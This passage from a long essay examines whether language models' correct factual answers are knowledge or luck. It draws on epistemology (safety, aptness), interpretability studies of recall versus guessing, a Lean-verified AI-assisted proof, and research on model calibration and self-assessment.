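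A harder case is a stable answer copied from one bad source. Say a small museum opened in 1887, and every page about it in the training text copies the date from a man who makes up dates and happened to write 1887. The model answers "1887" every time. The answer isn't sensitive, since the man would probably have written the same year if the museum had opened in 1890. It doesn't seem safe either, because he could easily have typed 1886 and the model would have repeated it. Asking the model the same question again wouldn't reveal this, because every run uses the same weights. We would have to examine the source or ask about other dates on the man's page. The problem isn't peculiar to language models, since a person who remembered the year from that page wouldn't know when the museum opened either.

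### Truths that could not have been false

A mathematical belief can be safe even when it is correct by luck. *Global Safety*, a paper in *Synthese*, describes Paige, who works out 12 × 13 on a calculator that, unknown to her, generates answers at random. It displays 156, which is correct. Paige doesn't know that the product is 156, but her belief is trivially safe, because the product couldn't have been anything else and so there is no possible world in which she believes this and is wrong. Sensitivity doesn't help, because it depends on what she would have believed if 12 × 13 had not been 156, which is impossible.

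A language model could be right by luck in the same way. Suppose it answers "yes" whenever someone asks whether a large odd number is prime. It is right every time it is asked about 7,919, which is necessarily prime. We can see that the answer is lucky only by asking about another number, such as 7,917, which the model would also call prime even though it is divisible by 3.

The problem also arises outside mathematics. In another case in the paper, colour-blind Fred believes that a frog is green, and every frog that could easily have been in front of him is green. His belief couldn't easily have been false, but he can't tell green from red. Likewise, if a model picked an Australian city at random and landed on Canberra, its answer would pass a test based only on whether Canberra could easily not have been the capital. So safety must also depend on whether the same method could easily have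 led to a false answer, even one about something else.

The shared-process argument is stronger when it rests on safety, the requirement that the method behind a belief could not easily have produced a false one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Pat, who draws cards from a hat and believes the sentences written on them. The first sentence is that oranges are fruits, and the next is that America is a province of Australia. Pat doesn't know that oranges are fruits, because she could easily have drawn a falsehood. A critic might say that a model's weights are like this hat. If the model's method is predicting text, and that method often gives false birthdays, then its answer "Canberra" isn't safe either.

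But the same reasoning would rule out much human knowledge. Suppose you look at a pencil on a desk and then walk backwards until it is a blur. If looking at the pencil were a single method at every distance, your mistakes from across the room would mean that you didn't know there was a pencil when you stood beside it. Williamson avoids this result by dividing methods very finely, so that seeing a dachshund and seeing a wolf, for example, count as different methods. He admits that safety then faces the generality problem, as reliabilism does. So the critic still has to show that a model uses the same method to name a well-known capital as it does to invent a birthday.

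*Global Safety* proposes considering only competent methods, and only the false answers that someone could easily have reached in the same inquiry. A model's invented birthdays would then be irrelevant when we ask it about capitals. But if a model calls every large odd number prime, its errors would still count against it, because its false answer about 7,917 belongs to the same inquiry as its correct answer about 7,919.

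### Success that comes from ability

Sosa later moved from safety to aptness, which he explains with an archer. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, and adroit if it shows skill. It is apt only if it hits *because* of the skill. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Sosa thinks a belief is knowledge only if it is apt, meaning that it is true because the believer is competent.

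"Canberra" looks apt if the model gives it because training stored the fact and the model can retrieve it across many wordings, but the one correct birthday in 20 does not look apt. The museum's date is more like the arrow in the wind, since the model retrieved what it had stored, but the date was right only because a careless man happened to type the right year. "Canberra" is also right because other people found out the capital and wrote it down, but so is the answer of a child who learned it at school, and we don't deny that she knows it.

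A belief can be apt without being safe. In a well-known example, Jones happens to look at the only real barn in a district full of convincing barn fronts with nothing behind them. Many philosophers think he doesn't know that it is a barn. A model could be in much the same position. Suppose a hoaxer has falsified every page about a county's churches except one, and the model has learned them all. A user asks for the date of the church the hoaxer missed, and the model correctly gives the date from the genuine page. It would have given a false answer about any other church in the county.

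Jones was looking at a real barn and his eyesight was working properly, so it is hard to deny that he was right because of his ability. Pritchard compares him to an archer who hits a target without realising that force fields protect all the other targets. The archer deserves credit for the shot. If Jones still doesn't know that he is looking at a barn, being right through ability isn't enough for knowledge.

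Safety isn't enough for knowledge either. Suppose an office chatbot makes up a room for each meeting, and an assistant then books whichever room it named. The chatbot's answers could not easily be false, yet it has no ability to find out where meetings are. In *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, Pritchard concludes that a theory of knowledge needs two separate conditions, one to exclude luck and one to require ability. A model's answer about Canberra may meet both, but its answer about the church meets only the ability condition.

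Other philosophers require more than ability for knowledge. As Fierro and colleagues report, Linda Zagzebski defines knowledge as belief that arises from acts of intellectual virtue and says virtues are properties of persons. On this definition, a model that isn't a person knows nothing, however safe its answers are.

### Right actions with wrong explanations

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, reports an experiment in which a language model seemed to succeed by luck. The model chose settings for a compiler, the software that turns source code into processor instructions, to make programs faster. It made ten attempts in each trial and explained each time why its choice should work. Its choices improved the result 72% of the time, but its explanations matched the measured changes only 41% of the time. In one case it predicted that its change would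 reduce cache misses, which occur when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program became up to 1.3% faster, but the cache-miss rate stayed at about 22.2%.

The pattern was reversed in a second task, tuning the training of a neural network, where 90% of the explanations matched the measurements but only 60% of the actions helped. At one point the model correctly diagnosed why training had become unstable, but its remedy increased the error by 52%.

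Chacón Sartori calls the successes with the compiler "veridically lucky". In Sosa's terms, they were accurate but not apt, so they would not count as knowledge.

The results don't fully support this verdict. A baker may know that kneading improves her bread but be wrong about why. She doesn't know the cause, but that doesn't mean her good loaves are lucky. Chacón Sartori suggests that the model's choices worked because its training text contained decades of sound rules of thumb about compilers. If so, the choices worked because of something the model had learned, which sounds like competence.

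The successes would be lucky if the model had chosen each setting *because of* its mistaken explanation, much as Smith inferred a truth from a falsehood about who would get the job. The experiment compared the explanations with what happened to the program, but did not test whether they caused the model's choices. One test would be to change the explanation before the model acts and see whether its choice changes. We would also need to know how often a setting picked at random makes a program faster, because 72% is impressive only if random picks succeed much less often. Chacón Sartori acknowledges that the scores for explanations could be off by 10–15 percentage points, and that two tasks show only that the mismatch can occur, not how common it is.

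The experiment does give some support to Kallay and Gehrman's complaint about justifications. A fluent explanation from this model was poor evidence of why its choice worked, so a user who trusted the choice because of the explanation would have done so for a bad reason.

### Checking the answers

A process that is usually wrong can be part of a method that is usually right. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets only 200 right. A checker then accepts 95% of the right answers and 1% of the wrong ones, which makes 190 right answers and 8 wrong ones. About 96% of the accepted answers are therefore right. If the model is right with probability *g*, and the checker accepts a right answer with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *b*, the proportion of accepted answers that are right is

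*ga* / (*ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*)

The rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers matters most. If it accepted 10% of them, only 70% of the accepted answers would be right. If it accepted only 1% of them, 93% of the accepted answers would be right, even if it also rejected half of the right answers.

These figures are averages over all the questions. If the model can never produce a particular person's correct birthday, every date the checker accepts for that person will be wrong. The calculation also assumes that the checker doesn't share the model's mistakes. A checker that learned from the same invented dates would approve them.

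A high percentage doesn't guarantee knowledge either. Someone whose raffle ticket has a 96% chance of losing doesn't know that it will lose. But a model's frequent errors don't mean that a checked answer is correct by luck. A man who tries one key after another may be lucky that the third one fits, but once it has turned the lock, his belief that it fits isn't correct by luck.

Checkers in mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer. If a checker accepted one in a million wrong proofs, and a model produced a right proof only once in 1,000 attempts, 99.9% of the accepted proofs would be right. The best-known example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which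 a computer can check every step.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved the hypothesis exactly as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Several checkers by different authors accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have themselves been proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof.

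The certificate followed four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out the week before in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog. One is that the statement in Lean must mean what people think it means. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code, about 38 came with code that didn't state the paper's main result. So even when a checker is almost perfect, people can be wrong about what it has checked. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

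Like 12 × 13 = 156, the Riemann hypothesis could not have been false, so even someone who believed it in 1990 because it sounded right held a trivially safe belief. The method is different now, since a faulty proof would very probably have failed the checks. A model can guess "true" or "false" and be right half the time, but nobody gets 17 million lines past a proof checker by chance. The proof is evidence of competence however many failed attempts came before it, though some of that competence was Alpöge's.

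### Who knows that the hypothesis is true

The people who ran the checks have a good claim to know that the hypothesis is true, even if they can't follow the proof. In *When science communicators spread misinformation*, the blogger sunshowers (2026) says that a system like Lean is meant to separate a statement's validity from anyone's understanding of it. If the system is sound and the software implements it correctly, we can trust the result without understanding the proof.

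De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, think that this leaves out much of what a proof is for. A traditional proof gives mathematicians a reason to believe a theorem that doesn't rest on anyone's word, because in principle they can go through it themselves. Nobody can do that easily here. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a written version would run to about 60,000 pages. (Alpöge had first said more than 250,000, and later called that a joke.)

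This is a strong objection to saying that mathematicians understand why the hypothesis is true, but a weaker one to saying that they know it is true. Someone who runs a checker doesn't have to take Alpöge's or Claude's word for anything. They rely on a computer, but people also rely on thermometers to know the temperature. Most people who know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true couldn't follow its proof and have to rely on mathematicians.

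It is harder to say whether Claude knows the result or whether Claude and Lean know it together. Unlike the teacher who crossed out the schoolgirl's mistakes, Lean had no answer key. It could reject a bad proof but couldn't find a good one, so the success depended on both Claude's search and Lean's check. If we count the two as one system, it succeeded by competence rather than luck, but we may still doubt whether such a system believes anything.

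If we count the model alone, the answer may depend on when we ask. Claude could use the results of checks while it worked, but finding the proof didn't change its weights. In a new conversation without web access, the same version would presumably answer that the hypothesis is unproved, because it learned that from its training text. So if Claude came to know that the hypothesis is true, that knowledge depended on the text it was working with and was not stored in its weights.

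## Recall and guessing inside the model

If a chatbot names the capital of Australia without searching for it, the answer has to come from the model's weights. The shared-process argument assumes that right and wrong answers come from the weights in the same way. This is true in the sense that every question passes through the same layers, but the same layers can perform different calculations, just as a pocket calculator uses one chip to add and to multiply. The premise is stronger and less obvious if it means that the network also does the same thing within its layers when it recalls a fact as when it makes one up. Researchers can test this version by changing the numbers inside a network partway through a calculation and seeing what happens to the answer.

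### Tracing a fact through the layers

The gap-filling test that Fabio Petroni and colleagues introduced in 2019 showed that models could supply many facts, but it didn't show where in the network those facts were. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) describes two later studies that tried to locate them.

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced a method called causal tracing. Suppose a model completes "Tokyo is the capital of" with "Japan". The researcher scrambles the numbers that represent "Tokyo" in the model, which makes "Japan" much less probable, and then restores the original hidden states one at a time. If restoring one makes "Japan" probable again, that state carried information used to produce the answer. In GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, the decisive states were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. They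 came from the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, so Meng and colleagues inferred that these blocks recall facts about the subject.

In 2023, Mor Geva and colleagues studied attention, the part of each layer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. They blocked it between particular tokens to see which connections an answer depended on. They concluded that the network first adds facts about the subject to the subject's hidden state, and that the last token of the prompt then extracts the fact needed to complete the sentence.

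Neither study found a single place in the model that stores a fact. The best place to edit a fact may differ from the place that causal tracing identifies. Researchers can use such interventions to learn which internal steps an answer depends on, which they can't learn from a correct answer alone.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have first identified Texas as the state, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. To test this, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, approximated the model with a more readable network containing 30 million "features", many of which become active when the text involves a recognisable concept. When they suppressed the features for Texas in the original model and activated those for California, it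 answered "Sacramento". So "Austin" had depended on a step that identified the state, though the researchers also found shortcuts operating alongside it.

### Four kinds of completion

Meng's and Geva's teams studied only correct answers and assumed that the model had recalled them, but Saynova and colleagues point out that it might not have. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored where she was born, or it may produce "Sweden" after any Swedish-sounding name. Saynova's team examined the 1,209 correct completions behind Meng's conclusion and found 510 that probably relied on shortcuts like this. In a separate count, they found 365 about subjects so obscure that the model had probably not memorised the fact.

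They therefore sorted completions by how the model seemed to reach them, using GPT-2 XL and two versions of Llama 2. A completion counted as a guess if it was the right type of thing, such as a city, but didn't keep appearing among the model's top three predictions when they reworded the prompt. To collect examples of shortcuts, they used prompts about invented people, about whom the model could have stored nothing, and kept the confident predictions that a name or a phrase could explain. A completion counted as exact recall if it was correct, confident, about a well-known subject and free of such clues. For comparison, they added ordinary sentences that didn't ask for a fact.

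Causal tracing gave different results for each group. Only exact recall depended heavily on the middle layers at the end of the subject's name, where Meng had located recall. Guesses depended more on late layers at the end of the prompt. Blocking attention from the last token to the subject in GPT-2 XL reduced the probability of the model's prediction by about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesses, 7% for ordinary text and hardly at all for shortcuts. A small network trained on the tracing results correctly sorted completions into the four groups 72–78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

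Saynova and colleagues also traced a mixture containing roughly equal numbers of recalled facts, shortcuts and guesses. The average looked like recall, even though about two-thirds of the sample was shortcuts and guesses. An average over a model's correct answers can therefore make several processes look like one.

These groups show that a model can arrive at an answer in several ways, some of which would make it right only by luck. They don't separate right answers from wrong ones, since only the exact-recall group had to be correct. The recalled facts were about well-known subjects and the shortcuts were about invented people, so some of the difference may come from how familiar the names were. A cleaner test would compare two questions about the same person, one whose answer the model has stored and one whose answer it has not.

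### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Familiarity itself matters a good deal. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. The models had 2 billion and 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The researchers counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into components that people can often interpret.

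One component was active almost only for known names, and another almost only for unknown ones, across all four categories. The first responded to "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men". The second responded to the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and to "20 Angry Men", which doesn't exist, and was also more active for songs released after the models' training data ended.

This could have been only a correlation, so the researchers changed the components and watched how the chat version of the model responded. They asked the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. Normally, it declined to answer some and invented answers to others. Strengthening the "unknown" component made it decline nearly all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that component's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" component had a smaller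 effect overall, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

The "unknown" component affects whether the model apologises, and it also seems to interfere with retrieval. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened it, the parts of the network that normally extract facts about a subject drew less on the subject's name. This is hard to reconcile with Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that no state inside a transformer corresponds to not knowing. At least for names, some models have a state that is active when they lack the facts and that makes them less likely to answer.

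Lindsey and colleagues found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside the chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked it in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. They traced the apology to "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features that respond to familiar names and known answers suppress these, and the model answers "Basketball".

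The researchers tested this account by activating the "known answer" features for Batkin. The model then named a sport apparently at random, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features for Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" instead of "basketball".

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They also had to change features by much more than those features normally vary. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from those successes, so the examples show that a model can work this way but not how often it does.

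### A paper that Karpathy didn't write

This arrangement can go wrong when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't co-write.

The model declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study. His name didn't activate the "known answer" features, so nothing suppressed the "can't answer" group. Karpathy's name did activate several of them, though less strongly than Jordan's had. This was apparently enough to hold back the refusal. Once the model began an answer, it had to name some paper, and a famous one in Karpathy's field was a plausible guess.

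To check that recognising the name had caused the mistake, the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features. The "can't answer" features became more active, and with enough suppression the model declined to answer. This is good evidence about why the model answered at all, but it doesn't show in the same detail how the model arrived at that particular title.

So in both the wrong answer about Karpathy and the right one about Jordan, a familiar name suppressed the refusal. The two answers may have had little else in common. The model had evidently stored that Jordan plays basketball, but its training data probably didn't include the claim that Karpathy wrote the ImageNet paper. A person can make a similar mistake when she recognises a man's face at a party, feels sure she knows his name, and calls him by someone else's.

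### Errors that look like recall

In other cases, the model produces right and wrong answers in more similar ways. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". He was born in Honolulu, but his name often occurs near "Chicago" in text. The model has drawn on something it learned about Obama, though not his birthplace, rather than choosing a city at random.

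Researchers gave Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model 12,293 incomplete sentences about people and things to test how often the models' wrong answers depended on what they had learned about the subject. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. They classed an error as dependent on that learning, or "associated", if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 other errors.

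The mix depended heavily on how popular the subject was, which they measured by visits to its Wikipedia page.

| Subject's popularity | Correct answers | Associated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| High | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Nearly all the errors about obscure subjects looked different from recall, but more than a quarter of the errors about popular subjects were associated errors. People presumably ask chatbots about popular subjects more often, so associated errors may be more common in everyday use than the totals suggest.

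Inside the network, the associated errors looked much like correct answers. The hidden states for the subject were about as strong, and just as much information passed from the subject to the end of the prompt. By a late layer, the hidden states at the end of the prompt varied widely between subjects for both. They varied less for the other errors, as we would expect if the wording of the question mattered more than the subject. The model also spread its probability over many answers when it made these other errors, but concentrated it on a few when it answered correctly or made an associated error.

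The difference also affected how well Llama could learn to decline questions. After Cheang and colleagues trained it to decline those on which it had made the other kind of error, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind. After the same training on associated errors, it declined only 33% of new questions of that type. We would expect this if associated errors share little inside the network that distinguishes them from correct answers.

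Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because Cheang and colleagues selected them for their strong dependence on the subject, which correct answers share. The researchers acknowledge this for attention and offer the other measurements as independent support. That is reasonable for the hidden states at the end of the prompt, which they didn't use to sort the errors, but less so for the experiments that again disrupt the subject's name and measure how much the answer changes.

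They also didn't sort the correct answers. They drew the line at the average for correct answers, so some of those must fall below it, and these may include lucky guesses. Even if every correct answer had been above the line, only 3,506 of the 4,912 recall-like answers there, or 71%, would have been right. So a strong dependence on the subject is quite weak evidence that this model has the fact it was asked for.

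This kind of error resembles the students' false memories of the word "sleep". "Chicago" is connected with Obama, as "sleep" was with the words they had heard. In both cases, the process that recalls the right word can also produce a wrong but related one.

### Facts that stay in the weights

The errors discussed so far came from a missing fact or a misleading association. But a model can also give a wrong answer when the right one is in its weights. Calderon and colleagues concluded this from models' outputs, and other researchers have found more direct evidence by looking inside smaller models.

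In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. They had each model answer every question 1,000 times and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. They then ranked the answers in several ways, including by the probability that the model would produce each one and with a probe, a small classifier they had trained on the model's hidden states for other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones.

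To score a ranking, they paired each right answer with each wrong one and counted how often the right one ranked higher. For example, they asked a Gemma model which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The list had two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Its probabilities ranked three of the eight pairs correctly. The probe ranked all eight correctly, so the model's hidden states contained information that its answers didn't reflect.

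Across all questions, the probe scored on average 40% higher than the best method that used only the model's output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 7.2% of cases, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had produced no correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the correct one a probability below 1%.

The probe is unlikely to have learned the facts itself, because the researchers trained it on different facts and it was too simple to work much out on its own. Chance is a more serious worry, but it could account for the 7.2% only if the lists of wrong answers were very short. Every attempt was wrong on 56% of the questions, and the 7.2% amounts to about one in eight of those. If a model's 1,000 attempts contained 20 different wrong answers, a random ranking would put the right answer first only once in 21 times.

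People also fail to produce words they know. Someone with a name on the tip of her tongue can often give its first letter, and hearing its first sound often brings it back. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested a similar cue on 16 models with up to 72 billion parameters, supplying the first token of the right answer and letting the model continue. On answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected 40–50% of them in all but the three weakest models.

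A cue can also make an answer easier to guess. Someone who is told that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" may guess Paris without having known it. To account for this, Sok and colleagues compared the right first token with a wrong one that suited the same type of question and to which the model had given about the same probability. Models usually changed their answer after either cue, but they continued more confidently from the right one in 60–67% of cases, where chance would give 50%. This modest effect suggests that the models had stored something about many of these answers. Some of the corrected errors were probably guesses helped by the cue.

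A model can also answer wrongly because the right answer has several names. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, describe a question whose answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave about 50% of the probability to tokens that could begin one of the cathedral's names, but split it among "Saint", "St" and others. "Mos", the beginning of a wrong answer, got 31%, more than any other single token, so greedy decoding selected it.

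In the nine chat models that Yeom and colleagues tested, 16–47% of wrong answers came when the model gave at least 20% of the probability to tokens that could begin the right answer. The share rose with the size of the model. In about 80% of these cases, though, the wrong answer began with the same token as the right one, so they are not strong evidence that larger models usually have the answer. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model outputs "Adam Levine", the probability on "Adam" may have been for Levine. Cases like the cathedral, where the model gave the right tokens that much probability but began with a different one, made up only 3–10% of all errors.

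For the largest models, we have to rely on behavioral evidence. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from Wikipedia's most and least visited pages. By their test, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the obscure ones. Of the stored facts, it could recall 85% of the popular ones but only 63% of the obscure ones without intermediate reasoning. So obscurity seems to affect recall much more than storage in this model.

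Reasoning before answering helped the models with 40–65% of the stored facts they had otherwise missed, and with at most 20% of the facts they seemed not to have stored. We would expect this difference if reasoning often helps a model find a fact it already has. But it could also arise if some facts were easier to work out than others, both from the passage that tested storage and by reasoning. Models also found it harder to supply a fact in reverse, such as naming the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Reversed questions were no harder than the others when they were multiple-choice, so the models could recognise connections they often failed to recall.

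These failures weaken the inference that a model's correct answers are guesses because it also makes errors. If a woman can't think of an actor's name on Monday and remembers it on Tuesday, we don't take Monday's failure to show that Tuesday's answer was a guess. Similarly, when a model answers one wording of a question wrongly and another correctly, the wrong answer may not show that the correct one was a guess.

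### One process or several

The premise holds if it means only that a model always predicts the next token, but it is too general if it means that right and wrong answers come from the same computation within the layers. A model draws heavily on a person's name when it recalls a fact about someone well known, but typically doesn't when it invents one about someone obscure. The second reading fits associated errors much better, because the model seems to produce "Chicago" in much the same way as it would produce "Honolulu".

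Even then, "Honolulu" wouldn't necessarily be right by accident. The clerk with the misprinted encyclopedia also used the same procedure for Canberra and Istanbul, and only what was printed on the page differed. With a model, the difference may be in which associations training has made strongest. Whether a correct answer is lucky would then depend on whether the model has stored the particular fact or only a general connection between two names, as it might with Obama and Chicago.

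A defender of the premise could also say that recall and guessing are two ends of a scale. Perhaps a model always uses the same process but has more stored information to draw on in some cases than in others. The experiments don't rule this out, because they mostly compare clear cases. Ferrando and colleagues discarded names about which the model got only one fact right, Saynova and colleagues kept only examples that met strict criteria, and Cheang and colleagues applied a cutoff to a continuous measurement. If recall and guessing do lie on a scale, the premise would be literally true, but this wouldn't help the argument much, because an answer that draws on a lot of stored information about the capital of Australia is still unlike a random date.

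It is uncertain how much of this applies to current models. The experiments on recall, familiar names and associated errors used models from 2019 to 2024, mostly with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a commercial product, but Anthropic has since released much more capable models. Ferrando and colleagues' interventions had weaker effects in their larger models, perhaps because those models use more mechanisms at once or because the tools captured less of what the models were doing.

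The causes of error also change with model size. In the Gemma 3 family, Calderon and colleagues found that the share of facts that a model had not stored and could not work out fell from 85% in the smallest version to 23% in the largest, while failures of recall became more common. A study of a small model may therefore exaggerate how often a current one guesses because it lacks the relevant fact. But when a current model names a birthday that its training text never mentioned or implied, it still cannot be recalling it.

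Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. A model might recall one fact, guess another and then reject the guess because the two conflict. The network runs many times before the user sees an answer, and a correct answer could depend on both recall and guesswork. To find out whether the answer was lucky, we would have to examine how the model used those steps, as well as what happened in its layers when it produced the final words.

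## Whether a model can tell what it knows from what it guesses

Researchers can look inside a model and find that one answer draws on a stored fact while another doesn't. The model itself may not be able to tell the difference. If it can't, some philosophers would deny that it knows even the facts it has stored.

### Access to one's own grounds

Internalists hold that a believer must be able to become aware, by reflecting, of whatever justifies her belief. Externalists, including process reliabilists, hold that facts she can't become aware of in this way, such as the reliability of her memory, can justify her belief.

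Suppose a woman at a quiz writes "1815" for the Battle of Waterloo and says she is only guessing. In fact she learned the date at school, and her answer came from that memory. An externalist can say that she knew the date, though one might doubt that she believed it. An internalist will probably say that she didn't know it, because as far as she could tell, her answer was no better than a random pick.

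Internalists disagree about how much access a knower needs. On the most demanding view, people know something only if they also know that they know it. This seems too strong, since toddlers know things without having any idea what knowledge is. A milder requirement, which a model could also meet, is that a knower behave differently when remembering and when guessing. For example, a toddler looking for biscuits might go straight to the right cupboard if she remembers where they are, but wander around the kitchen if she is guessing.

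Externalists who accept Goldman's condition that believers must not ignore evidence they already have should care about this as well.

### Two measures of confidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it gets 80% of answers right when its confidence is 80%. But a well-calibrated model may still fail to distinguish what it knows from what it guesses. The imaginary model correctly answered 57 of 60 questions about capitals and 6 of 40 about birthdays, or 63 out of 100 overall. If it attached a confidence of 63% to every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. If it attached 95% to the capitals and 15% to the birthdays, it would be just as well calibrated and much more useful.

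Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. It is 0.5 if every answer gets 63% confidence, about 0.91 if answers about capitals get 95% and answers about birthdays get 15%, and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

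### Why accurate prediction leads to invented dates

Pretraining tends to make a model well calibrated as a predictor of text. Kalai and colleagues show that this is why it invents birthdays. Their proof, which turns the model into a judge of whether an answer is valid, gives the bound

error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − *V*/*E* − δ

Here *V* is the number of valid answers to a question, *E* is the number of wrong ones, and δ measures miscalibration. The judge accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*. To find δ, we add up the probabilities the model gives the accepted answers and compare the total with how often those answers occur in the kind of text the model is learning to predict.

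For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose the model has never seen this person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. The judge is tested on the right date half the time and on a random wrong date the other half, so its error rate is 50%. No answer is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

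The bound holds because each of the judge's mistakes implies a larger mistake by the model. If the judge accepts a wrong date, the model has given that date a probability above 1/364, though the date makes up only 1/728 of the test. If the judge rejects the right date, the model has given that date very little probability. A calibrated model gives the rejected answers the same total probability as they have in real text, so nearly all of that probability must go to wrong dates.

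A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated in this sense because it gives all its probability to a response that rarely appears in the training text. Pretraining discourages this kind of miscalibration, since if a model gave the accepted answers too much probability overall, scaling that probability down would reduce the training loss.

The related result about birthdays that appear only once in the training text uses an idea from Alan Turing. If a collector catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net, Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that the next butterfly will belong to a species she hasn't caught. Similarly, the number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many are missing from it.

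In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) conclude that a model shouldn't stay calibrated in this sense after its later training. A chatbot that outputs "I don't know" when asked for an unlisted birthday is a poor predictor of text, but it gives the user a better idea of what it has stored. So a model's calibration about text can differ from its calibration about its own answers.

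### Asking the model

The simplest way to find out how confident a model is may be to ask it. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. They had a model propose an answer, then showed it the question and its proposed answer and asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". They took the probability the model gave to "(A)" as its confidence.

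This confidence was fairly well calibrated when the prompt included 20 worked examples, but typically stayed near 50% without them. Showing the model five of its own answers to the same question also helped, at least when the answers were short. When the researchers replaced one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", the models chose it too rarely and their calibration got worse.

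In a second experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained the models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. They had each model answer every trivia question 30 times, then trained it to predict the share of its answers that were correct. The largest model then scored an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. On tasks that weren't in this training, it scored 0.93 for arithmetic but only 0.61 for completing stories and 0.62 for mathematical word problems, and its confidence was often badly calibrated.

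A model could do well on this test just by learning which questions are hard for everyone, much as a teacher can predict which questions a pupil will get wrong. To check for this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. This suggests that each model's predictions relied partly on information about itself, but most of their accuracy may have come from estimating how hard the questions were.

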